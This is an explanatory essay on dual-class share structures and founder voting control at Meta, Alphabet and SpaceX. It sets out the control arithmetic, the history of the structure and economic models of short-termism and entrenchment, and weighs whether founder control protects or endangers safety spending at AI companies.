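# Founder Control and Dual-Class Shares as Insulation from Investor Pressure

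## How founders keep the votes of a listed company

Dual-class shares are two or more classes of common stock in one company that carry different numbers of votes per share. A company usually sets them up before its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its stock to the public. Outside investors then buy Class A shares with one vote each, while the founder and sometimes a few other insiders keep Class B shares with ten. A founder can therefore sell most of the company and still choose its board. The classes otherwise tend to be alike. Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026), for example, describes the rights of its three classes as identical except for voting.

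Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and SpaceX all have dual-class shares and develop advanced AI models. SpaceX joined this group in February 2026, when it acquired xAI, which makes the Grok models. Anthropic filed for an IPO in October 2026 with a variant in which one share, belonging to its seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

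### The arithmetic of control

A shareholder's voting rights are the fraction of all shareholder votes they can cast, and their cash-flow rights are the fraction of the company's profits and value that their shares entitle them to. The two fractions are equal when a company has a single class of stock. Dual-class shares can give a controller a larger fraction of the votes than of the cash-flow rights, and the difference is called the wedge.

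Suppose a founder owns a fraction *e* of all the shares, that every one of them has ten votes, and that everybody else's shares have one. For each share in the company the founder casts 10*e* votes and the others cast 1 − *e*. The founder's voting rights are then

10*e* / (10*e* + 1 − *e*) = 10*e* / (1 + 9*e*).

A majority requires this share to exceed one half, which means 20*e* > 1 + 9*e*, or *e* > 1/11, so just over 9.1% of the equity is enough. With *k* votes per share the threshold is 1/(*k* + 1), so twenty-vote shares would bring it below 5%. A founder with 20% of the equity has 71% of the votes. The wedge between votes and equity is widest, at about 52 percentage points, for a founder with 24% of the equity.

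Meta fits the formula almost exactly, because Mark Zuckerberg has 99.8% of the Class B shares and hardly any Class A. He owns 13.5% of the equity, based on the share counts in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). The formula gives 60.9% of the votes for that stake, and the company reports 60.8%. If the shares he sold turned into one-vote shares, as is usual, he could sell nearly a third of his holding before losing his voting majority.

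The simple formula does not work for Alphabet because the company also has Class C shares, which carry no votes. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that Larry Page held 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3% in April 2026, for a total of 52.7%. (The proxy adviser Glass Lewis gives 52.9% for the date of the annual meeting.) Their Class B shares make up only about 6% of all Alphabet stock. The formula would give them about 40% of the votes, but their actual share is higher because 45% of Alphabet's shares are Class C and have no vote. The proxy statement's ownership table leaves out any Class C stock the founders hold, so their cash-flow rights are at least about 6%. Shareholders who proposed equal voting in 2026 put the stake at roughly 11% or less; their text appears in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*.

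Elon Musk owns far more of SpaceX. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) puts him at about 42% of the cash-flow rights and over 80% of the votes. SpaceX's prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), projects 82.4% of the votes immediately after the offering. The formula would give 88%, which is too high because some of Musk's equity is one-vote stock and other insiders own a little of the Class B. Before the offering, he had 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, according to investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026).

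| Company | Founders in control | Voting rights | Cash-flow rights | Wedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | 13.5% | 47 points |
| Alphabet | Larry Page, Sergey Brin | 52.7% | roughly 6–11% | 42–47 points |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 82.4% | about 42% | about 40 points |

The wedge between a founder's votes and his economic stake matters because he can control a decision while other shareholders bear most of any loss. For each dollar of value Meta loses, Zuckerberg bears 13.5 cents and the other shareholders bear the rest. Musk bears about 42 cents at SpaceX. He has the firmest control of the four founders and also bears the largest share of the loss if he uses it badly.

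### Which channels of investor pressure stay open

Investor pressure is what shareholders can do to change a company's conduct, and it has seven main channels. Dual-class shares block the channels that are decided by a shareholder vote and leave the others largely unchanged.

**Director elections.** Shareholders elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. A controlling founder (one founder, or several acting together, with enough votes to decide most shareholder votes) can fill the board whatever the other shareholders want. SpaceX gives its founder more protection than Meta does. Its Class B holders elect a majority of the board as a separate group, so Musk would keep that majority even if new Class A stock reduced his share of the total vote below half. Fortune (2026) reported that only Class B votes can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. SpaceX is also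 a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some of the exchange's governance requirements.

**Shareholder proposals.** Investors can put resolutions on the ballot at the annual meeting. Most do not bind the board even if they pass, but directors at an ordinary company heed them for fear of losing the next election. Dual-class shares remove that fear, though investors can still submit proposals. Meta's 2026 ballot had ten shareholder proposals, and the board opposed all of them. Shareholders other than Zuckerberg have at most 39.2% of the votes, so a proposal he rejects fails even if all of them support it. Unification proposals seek to convert all share classes into one class with equal votes. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that these failed at Meta and Alphabet even though most independent shareholders (those other than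 the controlling founder and affiliated insiders) backed them.

**Activist campaigns.** An activist hedge fund buys a small stake, criticizes the strategy in public and threatens to win board seats. The threat is empty against a controlling founder. The activist also has little hope of abolishing the share structure, since, as Adams and Ferreira note, the unequal votes are set in the company's charter and can be undone only with the controller's consent. Some charters, however, have a sunset clause, which ends unequal voting after a set time or event. Shareholders can still try to persuade the company. Meta reports that in its latest round of investor meetings it met more than 50 shareholders, who together held about 40% of its stock.

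A hostile bidder who bought every Class A share in Meta would still hold a minority of the votes, so a sale can go ahead only if the founder agrees. Alphabet's Class B shares convert to Class A on transfer, so a founder who wants to sell can pass on the equity but not the extra votes.

**Lawsuits.** State law and company bylaws protect founders from shareholder lawsuits far more than the share structure does. The most important of these lawsuits is the derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, often against its own directors or controller. A 2025 Texas law lets corporations require shareholders to own as much as 3% of the stock before bringing one, as Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) explains. SpaceX, a Texas corporation, set a 3% minimum in its bylaws. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge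 Securities Class Actions* estimated that this stake would cost about $37 billion at a company valuation of $1.25 trillion. At the IPO valuation of $1.77 trillion, it would cost $53 billion. SpaceX has also adopted conditional mandatory arbitration and waivers of class actions and jury trials, terms that Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New* (2026) ranks among the most comprehensive of any major IPO. None of these protections requires a second class of stock, so a comparison of SpaceX with Meta or Alphabet that doesn't separate them from dual-class shares will credit or blame the shares for the effects of Texas law.

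Any shareholder can sell, and no charter can stop the share price from falling when many do. A fall reduces the founder's own wealth. Zuckerberg draws a salary of $1 and receives no new stock awards, so his financial interest in Meta is almost entirely the value of his shares, 12 million of which he has pledged as collateral for debt. A lower price also reduces the pay of executives and staff who receive stock, and they can leave. How much this disciplines a founder is uncertain, and depends on whether an already wealthy founder cares about losing some of that wealth and whether competitors are hiring.

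Investors can refuse to put in more money, and a founder cannot outvote them on that. This gives them more leverage when the company needs outside money. Meta had an operating profit of $83 billion in 2025 and can pay for a lot itself. SpaceX had revenue of $18.7 billion that year, an operating loss of $2.6 billion and capital spending of about $20.7 billion, of which $12.7 billion went to AI. It needed outside money, but in June 2026 it raised more than $85 billion on Musk's terms.

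Alphabet's fundraising that same month shows how little voting control a large share sale can take from founders. The company sold $18 billion of Class A and Class C stock to the public and $10 billion more to Berkshire Hathaway, offered $16.75 billion of convertible preferred stock, and arranged to sell up to another $40 billion of shares over time. It earmarked part of the proceeds for AI infrastructure. The $18 billion sale reduced the Class B holders' share of the votes only from about 58.9% to 58.8%, because half of the new shares had no votes and the rest had one each in a company with more than 14 billion votes outstanding. Investors could have demanded better voting terms in return for their money, but they did not get them at Alphabet or SpaceX. Their leverage when a company raises money depends on their willingness to walk away from a company they want to own.

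### From non-voting stock to the technology listings

Unequal voting rights are older than the technology industry. In 1898 the International Silver Company issued common stock without votes, an early American case. The practice spread, and critics attacked it loudly after the 1925 sale of the carmaker Dodge Brothers, in which bankers kept control of a large company through a small block of voting stock. In 1926 the New York Stock Exchange began to refuse new listings of non-voting common stock.

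That policy held, with a few exceptions, until the takeover wave of the 1980s. Managers who feared hostile bids then proposed recapitalizations that replaced a listed company's single class of stock with two. Shareholders often approved them in return for a slightly higher dividend. The New York exchange, worried about losing companies to its rivals, stopped enforcing its rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission tried to impose a ban in 1988, but a federal court struck it down in 1990. In 1994 the exchanges settled on a common rule that bars listed companies from reducing existing shareholders' votes but allows companies to list with unequal votes already in place. A founder who wants ten-vote shares therefore has to arrange them before the IPO.

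Google listed with dual-class shares in 2004, and Facebook, now Meta, did so in 2012. Adams and Ferreira compiled a database of US IPOs and found that dual-class companies rose from about 10% of IPOs in 2000 to about 35% in 2025, with most of the increase after 2010. Before 2015, technology companies were no more likely than others to list this way. From 2020 to 2025 most of them did, and in 2025 dual-class companies made up close to 95% of the market value of all technology IPOs. From 2013 to 2025, venture capitalists, who might have resisted, accepted dual-class shares in 39% of the IPOs of technology companies they had backed.

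Jay Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026), a widely used set of tables from the University of Florida, puts the 2025 figure higher, at 41% (37 of 90 IPOs). Adams and Ferreira use Ritter's data to identify companies with unequal votes, but they count a different set of companies. In particular, they exclude "Up-Cs", in which the listed corporation owns part of a partnership that runs the business, and the earlier owners typically hold partnership units alongside a special class of shares with votes but no dividends. Ritter's listed exclusions do not mention Up-Cs. With so few IPOs in a year, removing eight dual-class companies from Ritter's 90 would lower his figure to 35%.

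It is less clear why the structure spread. *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), which summarizes a study by Aggarwal and colleagues, reports that founder control was more common at young companies with valuable patents. The researchers interpret this as founders committing their firms to a long-term strategy. Adams and Ferreira also cite a less flattering explanation from Libson and Hannes, that institutional investors had pushed companies to dismantle their older takeover defenses, activists had become the main threat to incumbents, and dual-class shares were the defense still available. Both explanations fit the rise in numbers, but they differ on what founders wanted protection for.

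### What founders could do with the freedom

Social spending and safety investment matter most here. Social spending is money or effort that a company puts toward people or causes beyond what profit requires, such as a large donation. Safety investment is the money, staff time and computing power that an AI company uses, or the revenue it gives up, to reduce harm from its systems. A company that holds back a finished model for another month of testing makes a safety investment equal to the sales it loses.

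Some of that spending pays for itself by preventing lawsuits or winning cautious customers, and investors who expected this would support it under any share structure. Insulation matters only for spending that shareholders would vote down if they could. Economists class such spending as a private benefit of control, a term for anything a controller gains from running the company that other shareholders do not share, such as perquisites or the chance to pursue a cause. The category includes both corporate jets and unprofitable safety programs, and a founder's voting control protects both.

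Meta's board defends the company's share structure by saying it lets leaders focus on the long term. The structure frees them from shareholder pressure, but it doesn't guarantee that they will use that freedom for long-term goals. Zuckerberg could use his 60.8% of the votes to delay or release a risky product against investors' wishes.

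## The case that founder control protects long-term and mission spending

The complaint that shareholders make companies short-sighted predates Meta. In the 1980s, when hostile takeovers were common, American executives often said that stock market pressure kept them from pursuing long-term goals. Many economists thought this was an excuse, but the economist Jeremy Stein then showed that it could be true even if managers can't fool investors.

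### Why managers cut what investors cannot see

Stein (1988), in *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia*, assumed that shareholders know less about a company than its managers do. If earnings dip temporarily, shareholders may undervalue the stock, and a raider can then buy the company for less than it is worth. Managers who fear this prop up current profit at the expense of the future, especially when they care a lot about keeping control.

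A year later, Stein published a more general model in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989). In the model, a company's earnings have a lasting part and a temporary part. Investors see only the total, so they treat a good year as partial evidence of more good years. The manager can secretly raise this year's earnings by skipping investments, which lowers next year's earnings. The manager can hide these cuts only if outsiders can't tell the investments apart from ordinary costs. Anyone can see a new factory, but extra staff to look after clients, or low prices meant to win market share, may just look like poor cost control.

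Suppose the manager owns stock and expects to sell a fraction π of it at the market price, perhaps because a takeover would force the sale. Let *r* be the return investors require, and *a* the weight they give current earnings when they forecast future ones. An extra dollar of earnings today raises the forecast for every later year by *a* dollars, and so raises the value of the stock by *a*/*r*. The manager gains from this on the stock he sells, and bears next year's loss only on the fraction 1 − π that he keeps. He therefore skips every hidden investment that returns less than *h*, where

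1 + *h* = (1 + *r*)(1 + π*a*/*r*) / (1 − π).

A manager who never has to sell (π = 0) uses the right hurdle rate, *h* = *r*. If *r* is 10%, *a* is 0.2 and π is 5%, the hurdle rate rises to 27%, and the company passes up hidden investments that would have returned 25%.

Investors in this model know that managers inflate earnings, so they discount the figures. Managers keep inflating because investors would also discount the honest figures of a manager who stopped. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would be better off without the inflation, but if investors took the accounts at face value, managers would have an incentive to inflate them. In Stein's model, managers who care more about today's share price are more short-sighted. He was responding to the economist Michael Jensen, who had argued that managers who care about the share price won't be short-sighted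 because the market would see through it. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) develops the idea with a model in which managers who know that a setback is temporary underinvest to boost earnings and signal financial strength.

Dual-class shares lower π by removing the threat of a hostile takeover, but they don't remove another source of pressure that Stein identifies, the need to issue new stock. He notes that spare cash protects managers in much the same way as takeover defenses. By this reasoning, Zuckerberg, who can draw on Meta's profits, is better protected than Musk, who needed outside money for SpaceX and so had to care what investors thought of its latest figures.

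### Plans that investors might stop too early

Stein's managers do the damage themselves, out of fear, but investors can also stop a plan they have lost faith in. The law professors Goshen and Hamdani address this second danger in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). They use "idiosyncratic vision" to mean an entrepreneur's belief that her plan, properly carried out, will earn more than the market return. She often can't prove this to outsiders, because competitors might copy the plan if she revealed it, or because it might rest on her experience and intuition. More disclosure wouldn't settle the matter, since people with the same facts can still disagree about the future.

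Conflict between founders and investors tends to come midway through a plan, such as when a product is late and investors can't tell whether the founder is incompetent, lazy or unlucky. Investors have good reason to want the power to fire her or close the company, because some founders are incompetent. The founder wants control so that one setback doesn't end the plan.

Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first company and wanted to sell cars at once, while he wanted to perfect the design, and they eventually shut the company down. Investors in his second company replaced him with Henry Leland. Ford insisted on control of the third, the Ford Motor Company. Steve Jobs similarly left Apple in 1985 after its board rejected his strategy for the Macintosh Office. Neither story proves the founder was right. Leland renamed Ford's second company Cadillac and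 successfully produced the car Ford had designed, and Goshen and Hamdani say they use the case only to show why entrepreneurs value control.

The theory fits mission spending less well than it first appears. In the theory, an idiosyncratic vision is a plan to make money, and investors share the gains in proportion to their stakes. Goshen and Hamdani treat separately the pride, fame or political power that a founder gets from the business. They also suggest that investors' doubts may partly explain why investors let entrepreneurs keep control only while the entrepreneurs own most of the cash-flow rights. Zuckerberg, Musk and the Google founders all own less than half of those rights in their companies.

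### A quick project and a better slow one

Insulation also protects founders who deserve to lose their jobs. *Dual class IPOs* (Chemmanur and Jiao, 2012) models this drawback together with the benefit of patience. Chemmanur and Jiao had set out the model at length in a 2006 working paper, *Dual Class IPOs, Share Recapitalizations, and Unifications*.

A founder needs outside money for a project. He knows whether he is able or less able, but investors know only the odds that he is able, which the model treats as his reputation. He chooses a share structure and one of two projects. Investors can soon tell how well the quick project is going. The slow project looks weaker at first and is worth more than the quick one only if the founder is able. After the IPO, investors see a good or bad early sign of progress, and a rival may then try to take over. With a single class of shares, investors decide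 the contest by vote, backing the founder after a good sign and the rival after a bad one. With dual-class shares, the founder always wins.

Some invented numbers show what follows, with values in millions of dollars.

| | Quick project | Slow project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value under an able founder | 60 | 80 |
| Value under a less able founder who works hard | 40 | 40 |
| Value under a less able founder who shirks | 35 | 35 |
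| Chance of a good early sign, able founder | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of a good early sign, less able founder who works hard | 30% | 10% |

A rival who would make the company worth 50 always appears. Investors think there is a 40% chance the founder is able. He owns 20% of the shares under either structure and values being in charge at another 10.

If an able founder with a single class of shares picks the slow project, there is a 40% chance of a bad sign. Investors who see a bad sign cut their estimate of the chance that he is able from 40% to 23%. They then expect the company to be worth 49 under him and 50 under the rival, so they replace him. Their decision is reasonable, but wrong in his case. The risk of being replaced lowers the expected value of the slow project from 80 to 68.

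The founder anticipates this. The slow project gives him 20% of 68 plus a 60% chance of keeping the 10, or 19.6. The quick project makes the company worth only 59, but he has a 90% chance of keeping his job and expects 20.8, so he picks it. Investors' honest mistakes would have cost the company 12, and choosing the quick project to avoid them costs it another 9. With dual-class shares, he chooses the slow project, the company is worth 80 and he gets 26.

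A less able founder copies whatever the able one does, because any other choice would reveal that he is less able. Suppose hard work costs him 1.5, and shirking on the quick project would cut his chance of a good sign from 30% to 10%. With a single class of shares, he works hard because his job depends on it. With dual-class shares, his job is safe and hard work would add only 1 to the value of his stake, so he shirks and the company is worth 35. It would be worth 47 with a single class, mostly because the rival would usually replace him.

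Investors can't tell the two founders apart at the IPO, so they pay for the average. If a founder has a 40% chance of being able, the dual-class company is worth 53 and the single-class company 51.8. At 30%, the single-class company is worth more, 50.6 against 48.5. Similarly, in Chemmanur and Jiao's general model, founders choose dual-class shares when their reputation is high and the slow project is much better than the quick one, and a single class when their reputation is low and the two projects are close in value. The case for insulation can also lapse, and the model predicts that companies will return to equal votes after poor results, when the founder retires, or when the industry matures.

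A founder's decision to list with dual-class shares is weak evidence that the structure benefits investors, because founders also value being in charge. *Bucking the trend*, an article in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, tested whether newly listed companies choose dual-class shares because they are optimal or because managers want to protect their private benefits of control. Shareholder votes and changes in the types of companies going public pointed to private benefits.

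Founders may not need the extra votes if investors already trust them a great deal. In the example, if the founder is more than 43% likely to be able, investors would keep the founder even after a bad sign on the slow project. Chemmanur and Jiao exclude this case by assuming that a bad sign always turns the vote against the founder. The case may apply to some of the best-known technology founders, since *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) argues that star chief executives have significant power over their boards that doesn't come from formal rights.

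### From profit to purpose

In Google's 2004 *Founders' IPO Letter*, Larry Page and Sergey Brin made both a business case and a moral case for dual-class shares. Outside pressure, they wrote, too often leads companies to give up long-term opportunities to meet quarterly expectations. They would not give conventional earnings guidance, and they would fund projects with a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars. Investors would share fully in Google's economic future but have little say in its strategy. Page and Brin also wrote that Google had a responsibility to the world to provide free and unbiased access to information, and that the dual-class structure "helps ensure that this responsibility is met." They expected that meeting this responsibility would also raise the value of the shares, but they were ready to "forgo some short term gains" to do good. They warned investors that the long-term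 focus "may simply be the wrong business strategy," and that some studies had found that dual-class shares lower share prices.

Google's founders repeated the argument in the company's *2011 Founders' Letter*. By then, other founders had followed Google's example. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), the success of Google's IPO showed founders that the market would accept their using dual-class shares to keep control with far less than half of the cash-flow rights.

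Page and Brin cited newspaper companies as their precedent, saying that dual-class shares had let The New York Times Company, The Washington Post Company and Dow Jones concentrate on serious news whatever their quarterly results. Chemmanur and Jiao also use newspapers as an example, arguing that sacrificing editorial integrity for short-term profit can be disastrous for them. A commentator in The Independent drew the opposite lesson, arguing that the Post and the Times were in downward spirals that outside investors had no power to stop. Both views may be right, because a family can protect good journalism and still mismanage the business. The protection also lasts only as long as the family wants to provide it. Dow Jones's controlling family agreed to sell to Rupert Murdoch's News Corp in 2007, and the Grahams' company sold The Washington Post to Jeff Bezos in 2013.

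*Controlling Shareholders and Sustainable Corporate Governance* (2024), by the law and finance professor Alessio Pacces, applies the argument to climate change. Institutional investors say they want companies to develop low-carbon technology, but Pacces argues that they can't be relied on to keep supporting it, because they follow market prices, which are a poor guide to unproven technology. If demand for fossil fuels jumped, activist hedge funds would press companies to drop low-carbon work, and the big index funds would probably support the hedge funds. Index funds aren't set up to judge one company's technology, and they also own the refineries and engine makers that a breakthrough could make worthless. Nobody can fire a controlling shareholder, who can therefore keep developing the technology until it works, it fails or the money runs out.

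Pacces sees private benefits of control as useful because they can motivate someone to attempt a breakthrough. These benefits include the satisfaction of succeeding and, later, the premium a buyer would pay for control. But Pacces concedes that a controller may prefer a more profitable plan with high emissions. He therefore proposes that climate-minded investors pay more for low-vote shares in return for two sunset clauses. One would give every share equal votes if the controller sold out before the company met an ambitious emissions target, so the controller would lose the control premium. The other would end unequal voting if the controller sold enough shares to bring his stake below an agreed fraction of the equity at the IPO. Neither clause has a deadline, and issuing new shares to raise money would not trigger the second.

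### The argument applied to AI safety

Like the spending that Stein's managers cut, safety work at an AI company costs money now and is hard for outsiders to value. Outsiders can see a data center, but in the accounts, testing a model for dangerous behavior and making it more capable both appear as research spending. If Stein is right, managers under investor pressure would cut testing time and safety staff but spare the data centers. Chemmanur and Jiao's slow project eventually pays off and proves the doubters wrong, whereas the only result of successful safety work may be that an accident doesn't happen. Defenders of safety work therefore need votes to protect it, because they can't count on results to win over investors.

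This argument assumes that investors would cut safety spending if they could, that the founder wants that spending, and that the founder has sound judgment about it.

Some evidence contradicts the idea that investors punish long-term spending. Jensen cited a study by McConnell and Muscarella, who found that stock prices outside the oil industry rose when companies announced more investment. He also pointed out that start-ups such as the biotechnology company Genentech had high share prices while losing money. Stein replied that if managers set their hurdle too high, any project they do announce must be unusually good, so the price should rise. Announced projects are also visible to investors. He conceded more about start-ups, whose current earnings are a poor predictor of future earnings. That makes *a* small, which weakens the pressure but doesn't remove it. With *a* at zero, the hurdle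 in the earlier example falls from 27% to 16%, still above the correct 10%. The pressure may also be weaker on AI developers that are still losing money, though investors who judge them by revenue growth would tempt managers to boost current revenue instead of current earnings. Goshen and Hamdani accept that researchers disagree about whether markets are short-sighted, but think the theory and some of the evidence support the view that they are.

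Investors' patience matters less when the benefits of safety work go mainly to people outside the company. Even investors who fully understand the work and take a very long view could vote to cut it. The premise that investors would cut such spending if they had control is most plausible here, but defenders of founder control can no longer argue that investors will eventually be glad of the spending.

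A founder's votes protect whatever the founder wants, which may not include investment in safety. Adams and Ferreira quote Musk, who defended his demand for more control at Tesla, which has a single class of shares, by saying he didn't feel comfortable "building a robot army" and then being ousted. He gave a reason for keeping his job but made no commitment about how he would use it. Defenders can reply that investors choose which founders to back, and that dual-class shares make it cheap for founders to be generous. Other shareholders would bear most of the cost of anything Meta gave up for safety, so Zuckerberg would need to care about safety only a little to spend a lot on it. But the same is true of every other ambition he has. Pacces proposes making control conditional on results, but he chose climate change partly because it is easier to measure than other social goals. AI safety has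 no agreed measure comparable to tons of carbon dioxide.

The premise that founders have sound judgment is the hardest to defend. A founder may pursue "a costly, fanciful vision" that exposes the company to excessive risk (*Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). Adams and Ferreira observe that any arrangement that protects the right visionaries will also protect the wrong ones. In an earlier draft of his article, Pacces (2023) adds that a controller with a smaller stake has less reason to admit failure. This is a particular worry at Alphabet, whose founders own an even smaller stake than Zuckerberg does in Meta.

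One reply is that dual-class shares can make it easier to replace a founder with someone better. Adams and Ferreira describe a model by Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner in which a founder who must sell a large stake to hand over control holds out for too high a price, and the deal collapses. If votes can change hands without most of the equity, the two sides have less to bargain over. In the simplest version of the model, the founder cares only about the company's value, so it poorly describes a founder who wants control for the sake of a mission.

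Goshen and Hamdani instead say that lawmakers don't need to know in advance which founders are right, or even how many, as long as some of them will succeed. This makes sense for ordinary business risks. An investor with shares in fifty companies can absorb the losses from many failed visions if one succeeds as Ford did. But if a founder wrongly decides that a dangerous AI system is safe to release, the harm could fall on people who own no shares, and the success of other founders would not make up for it.

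## The case that founder control leaves leaders answerable to no one

Critics of dual-class shares usually start with the other shareholders, who bear most of the losses from a controlling founder's mistakes but can't remove him. In an ordinary company, the chief executive may own very little stock, but shareholders can replace him. They can't replace a majority owner, but he bears most of any loss he causes. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, pointed out that neither check applies to a founder who controls the votes with a small stake. They then calculated how much value such a founder would be willing to destroy.

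### How much value a founder would give up

Suppose the founder holds a fraction *a* of the cash-flow rights and must choose between projects X and Y. Each project has a total value V, which includes the founder's private benefit B. Shareholders divide the rest, V − B, in proportion to their stakes. The founder therefore gets *a*(V − B) + B from a project, which equals *a*V + (1 − *a*)B. He prefers X if

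*a*V(X) + (1 − *a*)B(X) > *a*V(Y) + (1 − *a*)B(Y),

and rearranging gives

V(Y) − V(X) < ((1 − *a*)/*a*) × (B(X) − B(Y)).

The left side is the value lost when the founder chooses X even though Y is worth more. The right side is his extra private benefit from X, multiplied by a ratio that depends only on his stake. If he owns 50% of the equity, the ratio is 1, so he would accept a total loss of up to $100 million for an extra private benefit of $100 million. If he owns 13%, just under Zuckerberg's stake in Meta, the ratio is about 6.7, and he would accept a total loss of up to $669 million for the same benefit. At that limit, the company's stock loses $769 million of its value. The founder's own shares account for $100 million of this, which his private benefit offsets, and the other shareholders lose the remaining $669 million.

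| Founder's stake | Ratio (1 − *a*)/*a* | Largest fall in stock value he would accept for a $100 million private benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.0 | $200 million |
| 42% (Musk at SpaceX) | 1.4 | $238 million |
| 13% (close to Zuckerberg at Meta) | 6.7 | $769 million |
| 11% (high estimate for Page and Brin at Alphabet) | 8.1 | $909 million |
| 6% (low estimate for Page and Brin) | 15.7 | $1.67 billion |

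The Alphabet rows treat Page and Brin as one person. Each man alone would bear even less of the cost of a project that only he enjoys. But neither has a majority of the votes without the other, who would share the cost and get none of the benefit.

The ratio rises faster as the founder's stake shrinks. It goes from 2.3 to 3 when the stake falls from 30% to 25%, and from 9 to 19 when the stake falls from 10% to 5%.

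The same arithmetic makes founders reluctant to sell. If a founder with 10% of the equity gets private benefits worth 5% of a division's value, he will refuse any offer below 1.45 times that value. Selling the whole company is harder still when every shareholder must get the same price per share. If the founder owns 20% and his private benefits make up half of the company's total value, a buyer would have to triple that total value before the founder gained from a sale.

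These figures are upper limits on what a self-interested founder would tolerate. They don't show how often he gets the chance, and Bebchuk and colleagues said that reputation and law might keep the actual losses much smaller.

### Keeping control while selling the shares

A founder's stake can also shrink after the IPO. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2018), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, criticized the debate over dual-class shares for treating all dual-class companies alike. They were most worried about controllers with less than 15% of the equity, a group that now includes Zuckerberg, Page and Brin but not Musk. Such controllers have weak financial incentives and are entrenched, meaning they can keep their jobs despite poor performance. If a founder sells down from 25% to 5% of the equity and keeps a majority of the votes, he has as much power as before. But the fall in the company's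 market value he would accept for a $100 million private benefit rises from $400 million to $2 billion.

Many charters let a controller keep control with a small share of the equity. Bebchuk and Kastiel read the governance documents of 122 controlled dual-class companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American stocks. At a substantial majority of them, the controller could keep control with less than 10% of the equity, and at a sizable fraction, with less than 5%. The two founders of Snap, which owns Snapchat, had about 18% each after its IPO and could have sold down to 1.4% each without losing control.

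In 2016, Facebook tried to loosen its limits on Zuckerberg's control. He used his votes to approve a plan that would have let him sell two-thirds of his shares and still control the company. He would have held about 4% of the equity, and other shareholders about 24 times as much. Facebook dropped the plan in 2017 after a lawsuit in which Bebchuk served as an expert.

Bebchuk and Kastiel concede that a founder with a small stake may take risks that diversified shareholders want but that a majority owner, with a fortune tied up in one company, may be too cautious to take. They think this possible advantage has to be weighed against entrenchment and weak incentives.

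### One discount for safety and vanity

The temptations Bebchuk and Kastiel list include buying from a company the founder owns, making acquisitions for the sake of size, staying on as chief executive too long, and pursuing a strategy that would "move the world in a direction that he favors." In their analysis, pursuing a cause distorts the founder's choices in the same way as a self-serving deal.

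The inequality applies whatever the money is spent on, though this inference goes a step beyond their argument. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on something that will never earn any money. A founder with 13% of the equity bears $130 million of the cost, whether the money goes to safety research or to a vanity project. He gains if the spending is worth more than that to him. The threshold would be $500 million if he held half the equity, and $1 billion if he paid for it all himself. A smaller stake lowers his cost equally for both projects, so his choice between them depends on his own aims.

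Critics can fairly call such spending a loss to shareholders, but V covers only the company and its founder, so the spending may still be good for the world. Suppose that delaying an AI model to fix a flaw costs shareholders $1 billion and spares the public $5 billion of harm, and that the founder values the delay at $200 million. Under the formula, he has wasted $800 million, while releasing the flawed model to earn the extra $1 billion would count as a gain.

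A small stake also weakens the profit motive for skipping the delay, since doing so would earn a founder with 13% only $130 million. But if he badly wants to be first with a new technology, the small stake makes skipping the delay more tempting, because an accident that costs the company $1 billion costs him $130 million. He may be willing to accept that loss to be first.

### Open MIC's case about AI companies

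In May 2026, weeks before SpaceX went public, the shareholder advocacy group Open MIC published *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI*. The group said that AI is too consequential for a few "founder kings" to govern without answering to investors or the public. It asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic would follow SpaceX's path. It also argued that investors should press for better terms before companies list, because they have the most leverage then. Anthropic's October filing set up five classes of common stock and, as Lichtenberg reported, offered only one for sale.

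Open MIC's main precedent is social media, where it blames founders' insulation from investors for both harm to users and persistently poor financial results. These complaints support equal votes only when a product both hurts users and loses money, because shareholders then have a financial reason to stop it. But a feature that keeps teenagers on an app for longer also sells more advertising, and shareholders might have voted for more of it. An AI company under investor control could likewise be slow to drop a dangerous product that makes money, even if it quickly dropped a founder's expensive mistakes.

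Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, similarly objected that founders and their financial backers would steer AI with little chance for ordinary shareholders "or anyone else" to weigh in. It acknowledged that it lacked full information about how SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic were governed. Equal votes would help only the shareholders, and everyone else would still have to rely on regulators, courts or the shareholders' goodwill.

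Even so, shareholder votes would provide a check that a controlling founder doesn't face. A reckless founder with a majority of the votes needs nobody's agreement, while a chief executive without a majority has to keep the confidence of many investors. Some of them will worry about lawsuits, regulation and the other companies they own. How much they worry about safety is a factual question that can't be settled from the inequality.

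### The pension funds' position

The Council of Institutional Investors, an American association whose members include public, union and corporate pension funds, adopted one share, one vote as its first policy when it formed in 1985. Its case against founder control doesn't depend on AI. In a remark quoted in The Star's *From Meta to SpaceX* (2026), the council warned that a "founder-knows-best approach" can blind executives to the need for a new strategy.

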